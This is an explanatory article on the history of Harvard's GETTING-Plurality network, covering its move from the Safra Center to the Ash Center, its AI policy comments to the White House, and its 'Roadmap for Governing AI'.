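The white paper's first audience was the blockchain community. On March 20, 2023, probably the day after the launch, the Web3 podcast GreenPill (2023) released an episode in which Allen and Weyl discussed the paper. But none of the network's four focus areas mentions blockchain, and generative AI is listed first.

The link is partly a worry about forgery, which also led Microsoft to relaunch its research group. Allen and colleagues argue that AI could produce perfect fake identity documents and property titles, which would make blockchain developers' verification tools more useful. Siddarth and Weyl made the same connection in 2022, listing the origin of AI-generated content among three problems that decentralized technologies might help solve. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's summary of a television interview, Allen also feared that AI could now impersonate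 anyone with a digital footprint.

The method also transfers easily beyond blockchain, since little in the four requirements or the five democratic values is specific to it, and the white paper presents its framework as one for decisions under uncertainty more generally. The launch statement repeats the white paper's language about radical innovation, injustice and catastrophe almost word for word, but lists artificial intelligence before decentralized social technologies as a cause of the constitutional moment. The network's later "Roadmap for Governing AI" keeps human flourishing as the goal, according to the Ash Center.

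Allen soon applied the argument about distance to AI. In *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*, an April newspaper column, Allen (2023) wrote that social media had already removed one support of democratic institutions and that generative AI would now help bad actors spread misinformation faster. The column suggested ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, as one possible way to limit faction now that distance no longer did. For AI, it recommended outside audits of models, faster work on technical standards, and regulation of the computing power used for training.

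Allen had also signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Her support for a pause is in tension with the white paper, which proclaims a duty to experiment and rejects halting a technology until its risks are known. The two positions are compatible if a pause is one of the limits that prudent vigilance allows, and Allen argued that it would give democracy time both to govern the technology and to try using it. But the white paper gives no rule for when vigilance should lead to a halt, so readers could not have used it to decide whether to sign the letter.

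## What became of the network after it left the Safra Center?

The network moved with Allen to the Ash Center in 2023, most likely between July and November, and is still part of Allen's lab there. Since the move, it has held a summit and a series of workshops, and its members have commented on federal policy for AI and privacy. The latest work found under the network's name dates from mid-2025. The lab has published more on technology since then, but not under that name.

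### The move to the Kennedy School

Allen's term as director of the Safra Center ended in the summer of 2023. Eric Beerbohm, a professor of government who writes about democracy and the responsibilities of citizens, took over on July 1, according to the center. He had worked with it since 2009 and was the first director of its undergraduate fellowships.

By then Allen probably had a second base at Harvard. An undated biography from More Perfect, an alliance of democracy groups, places her "Democracy Renovation Project" at the Ash Center while the civics curriculum project was still at the Safra Center. A similar biography, the Foresight Institute's *Danielle Allen*, calls her book *Justice by Means of Democracy* forthcoming, so it must predate the book's publication in 2023. The project seems to have developed into the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which joined the Ash Center's flagship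 programs in 2023.

The Harvard Crimson (2023) was calling Allen the lab's director by early November. On November 7 the network hosted a one-day meeting, which the Ash Center's *Summit on AI and Democracy* covers, describing the network as part of the Allen Lab. The Ash Center wrote that description after the event, so it may not reflect the network's status that day. But it fits the *Crimson* article, and by January 2024 the lab was publishing a paper by the network's leading members.

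No announcement or explanation of the transfer has turned up from either center. The most likely reason is that Allen led the network and had changed jobs. The closest thing to an official account is the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Annual Report 2023-2024*, in which Beerbohm writes that several of the center's signature projects had moved elsewhere. The civics project, for example, split between Harvard's education school and a new nonprofit. The center also closed JHD, the policy program to which the network had belonged, and "offboarded" each of its projects so that the research teams could continue outside the center. The *Annual Report* does not state when the network left or where it went.

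The report does mention the network once. Woojin Lim, one of the white paper's authors, spent part of the year researching AI governance "for GETTING-Plurality in collaboration with" JHD. So some joint work continued after the change of director, though the wording suggests two separate organizations. Beerbohm also presented at the November summit, which shows that the centers were in touch but not that they shared the network. Both centers give their address as 124 Mount Auburn Street in Cambridge, so keeping in touch was probably easy.

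Other people from JHD also became involved with Allen's lab. The Safra Center's report for 2022–23 lists three JHD research associates and fellows. One of them, the bioethicist Anna Lewis, is now a member of the network, and another, Benjamin Barsky, became an affiliate of the lab. The Safra Center remained interested in AI but chose a different audience. In June 2024 it held a forum on AI ethics for corporate directors, reasoning that companies could develop good practices while governments were still catching up.

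Neither host has divided the network's history into official periods. Going by host, there are three: the preparation from 2020 to March 2023, the months at the Safra Center, and the years at the Ash Center. The Safra period lasted somewhere between three and a half and seven and a half months, depending on when the transfer took place. (Microsoft's launch post also mentions a "phase one", but this was a stage of Microsoft's own program.)

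### Comments to the White House in 2023

The network's first known advice to the federal government came around the time of the move. On May 23, 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for views on national AI priorities, according to Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023). Data & Society, a research institute, dated its reply July 7, and another group replied the same day. The network's memos are undated, but its members probably sent them in June or early July, when the Safra Center was changing directors.

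The request covered five topics, which CAIDP's *OSTP RFI* lists. The network responded on three of them, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*:

- The democracy memo covered ways to use AI to strengthen democratic institutions as well as ways to protect them from it.
- The national security memo defined key concepts, sorted categories of AI into "hazard tiers", and outlined how regulators could be organized.
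- The economic memo made recommendations on growth and good jobs. New America, which had been a partner in JHD, helped to write it.

The network wrote no separate memo on civil rights or on innovation in public services. The lack of one on public services is a little surprising, because better government through technology is half of the network's stated purpose, but the democracy memo may have covered some of that topic.

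### The summit and the workshops

The November summit consisted of short "lightning talks" and breakout groups. Its themes were how to govern technologies such as AI, how to use new tools to support democracy and collective intelligence, and how to give the public more say in the development of AI. The first two match the two halves of the network's name. The third did not have its own heading among the four focus areas the network announced at its launch.

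The Ash Center names 25 presenters, 13 of whom are on the network's current roster as leaders, members or alumni, so the summit was partly an internal meeting. The Ash Center's account includes the themes and names, but not what anyone argued or whether the participants agreed on anything.

The workshops usually pair an author with a commentator, but the network has also used the series for panels. In 2024 it held one on AI and that year's elections with Connection Science, a group at the MIT Media Lab. The speakers in the Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* were Allen, Sandy Pentland of MIT and Nate Persily of Stanford, who were to discuss the subject from the perspectives of philosophy, technology and law respectively. At least 64 countries, with about 49 percent of the world's population, were due to vote that year (Ash Center, 2024). Allen told the audience that polls showed widespread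 public anxiety about what AI would do to elections.

In another session Allen presented "A Roadmap for Governing AI", the fullest statement of the group's ideas since the founding white paper. Rob Reich, who holds a chair in the social ethics of science and technology at Stanford, gave the commentary. The Ash Center has posted a video of the session, but no written version of Reich's response has turned up.

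### "A Roadmap for Governing AI"

Allen wrote the paper with five other people on the network's roster: Sarah Hubbard, Lim, Stanger, Wagman and Zalesne. The Ash Center published it in January 2024 as an occasional paper. Its cover identifies it as a product of the Allen Lab, so it is strictly the lab's publication, not the network's. *A roadmap for governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), the version in the journal *AI and Ethics*, has a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen, who is also a network member.

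The target is a habit of mind that the authors find in most existing AI policy. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, take four steps:

1. They define the field's central concepts and separate different forms of technological harm and risk.
2. They review the ethical frameworks that governments and others around the world already use for new technology.
3. They set out their own alternative, based on Allen's "power-sharing liberalism".
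4. They work through the tasks of governance that any policy based on this alternative would have to accomplish.

They then propose "implementation vehicles", meaning ways to carry out those tasks.

The authors want governance to begin with a positive purpose, human flourishing, as in the white paper, rather than merely react, punish and protect the status quo. They argue that people can flourish only if their political system is stable and they have economic power of their own. A government that accepts this has to look beyond narrow risks and invest on a scale that matches the larger risks and opportunities it finds.

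For software that ranks job applicants, a regulator concerned with narrow risk might test for racial bias and fine the seller if the software failed. Under the paper's approach, the government would also have to ask whether AI was closing off routes into decent work, and perhaps pay for new ones. A country that neglected this could be governing AI badly even if its hiring software were perfectly unbiased.

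This wider view is based on power-sharing liberalism. According to the abstract of *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), the philosophy restores protection for positive liberties, such as a share in governing society. Many liberal theories give priority to negative liberties, or freedom from interference. The difference matters for AI because a few companies could respect everyone's privacy and still make all the important decisions about the technology. That would be seriously objectionable under Allen's theory but might be mostly acceptable under one concerned only with interference. The white paper had used Allen's theory to judge particular technologies, and the *Roadmap* uses it to propose a program for governments.

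The paper's description of rival approaches is too harsh in one respect. The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on a month before the paper appeared, requires makers of high-risk systems to meet certain standards before selling them, which is neither reactive nor mainly punitive. But the Act is still a way of managing risk, so the criticism that rival approaches are narrow holds up better than the criticism that they are reactive.

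A harder problem is that flourishing is so broad a goal that almost any public spending could serve it. Its two conditions can also conflict. Rapid automation might make most people richer while disrupting whole regions and destabilizing politics. A government would then need to know how much stability to give up for how much prosperity, and it couldn't work that out from the goal of flourishing alone.

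### Advice to Washington in 2025

In 2025 the network sent the government at least three more sets of comments, on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, a national plan for AI research, and the Privacy Act of 1974, which controls how federal agencies handle personal records. *GETTING-Plurality Comments on Modernizing the Privacy Act of 1974* responded to a request from Representative Lori Trahan. Ajeet Singh, a physician who works on clinical data, and Lewis, who studies the ethics of genetics, brought medical expertise to the comments, which they wrote with colleagues. The Ash Center adds a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

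The Action Plan comment is the most informative about the group's recent views. Hubbard, Wagman, Stanger and others compiled it for the GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025). They begin with "public AI", meaning public ownership of some of what AI systems need, such as computing power. They say this would complement private development and reduce the government's dependence on a few companies. They also ask the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute, hire more technical experts, and buy technology from several suppliers so that none gains too much power.

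The worry about concentrated power goes back to *How AI Fails Us*, but the justification has changed. The 2025 comment calls public AI "a national security imperative" and cites competition with China, perhaps to appeal to a Trump White House. It also praises the first Trump administration's AI policy.

The comment recommends modeling international AI rules on the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and has experts assess how well countries meet them. An AI equivalent would set baseline safety standards, have countries write them into national policy, and send independent experts to check compliance. Companies would face the same obligations everywhere, so they could not escape them by relocating. Wagman knows this system from earlier work as an anti-money-laundering official.

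The model is attractive because it doesn't require a world government or even a treaty. But the Task Force gets leverage from publicly listing countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere warier of dealing with them. The comment urges enforceable global standards for AI without identifying a comparable penalty. It is more cautious about domestic regulation, asking the administration only to "consider" whether it is necessary.

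The comment's account of the dangers is weaker. It warns of AI-driven terror, fraud, cyberattacks and election interference, and predicts that without intervention AI will pose an "existential challenge to free societies". It cites no evidence for these claims. The section on work does cite research, including a Pew survey in which workers were more worried than hopeful about AI. Its proposals are unusually concrete. Universities that produce many technical graduates would expect those graduates to spend some time in national service, and state and local works programs would employ people displaced by AI.

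The comment on the research plan was probably the last of the three. The Ash Center's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* page lists it first, in what seems to be newest-to-oldest order, and the file's web address suggests a date of June 2025. *GETTING-Plurality Comments on the Development of a 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (GETTING-Plurality Research Network, 2025) lists Singh, Hubbard and Stanger as its authors and supports the research priorities of the first Trump administration. Anyone may respond to a public request for comment, so none of the three comments is evidence that the network influenced policy.

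### Leadership and activity in 2026

The network is now part of the Technology and Democracy program at the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. Hubbard, the program's associate director, is listed with Allen among the network's leaders and was the contact for the Action Plan comment. She had earlier held a technology fellowship at the Kennedy School's Belfer Center. Stanger was co-director and "co-investigator" of the network from February 2024 to January 2026. "Co-investigator" usually refers to a role on a research grant, but no grant has been identified. The lab still lists Stanger among the network's leaders, with those dates, and names no successor.

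All four people whom the Safra Center named alongside Allen at the launch are still on the network's roster. It also lists three graduate students and six alumni, among them Lim and Siddarth. Technology companies besides Microsoft are represented too. Manon Revel works at Meta and Eliza Oak at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and one former member, Zoë Hitzig, is at OpenAI.

The partners seem to have stayed too. MINT Lab's description of the network at its new home names the same nine organizations as the launch statement. All nine may still be collaborating with the network, or the list may have been copied from the earlier statement.

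It is harder to tell how active the network is today. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance (GETTING-Plurality)*, a directory entry last changed in March 2026, marks it as active. The Technology and Democracy program still describes the network as central to its work. But the Allen Lab's general description of itself, as of late November 2026, does not mention the network.

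The lab itself has recently produced several pieces on technology, including a field report by Hillary Lehr on AI in the 2026 midterm elections, a brief on what the results mean for technology policy, and a case study by Yen-Lin Huang of digital identity in Taiwan. The Ash Center describes Lehr and Huang as fellows of the lab and credits none of the three pieces to the network. The network's founders had hoped decentralized technologies would help with Huang's subject, how to prove who you are online without giving up your privacy. The network's members may still be meeting on Zoom to discuss such work without publishing anything, but no recent publication that can be found carries the network's name.
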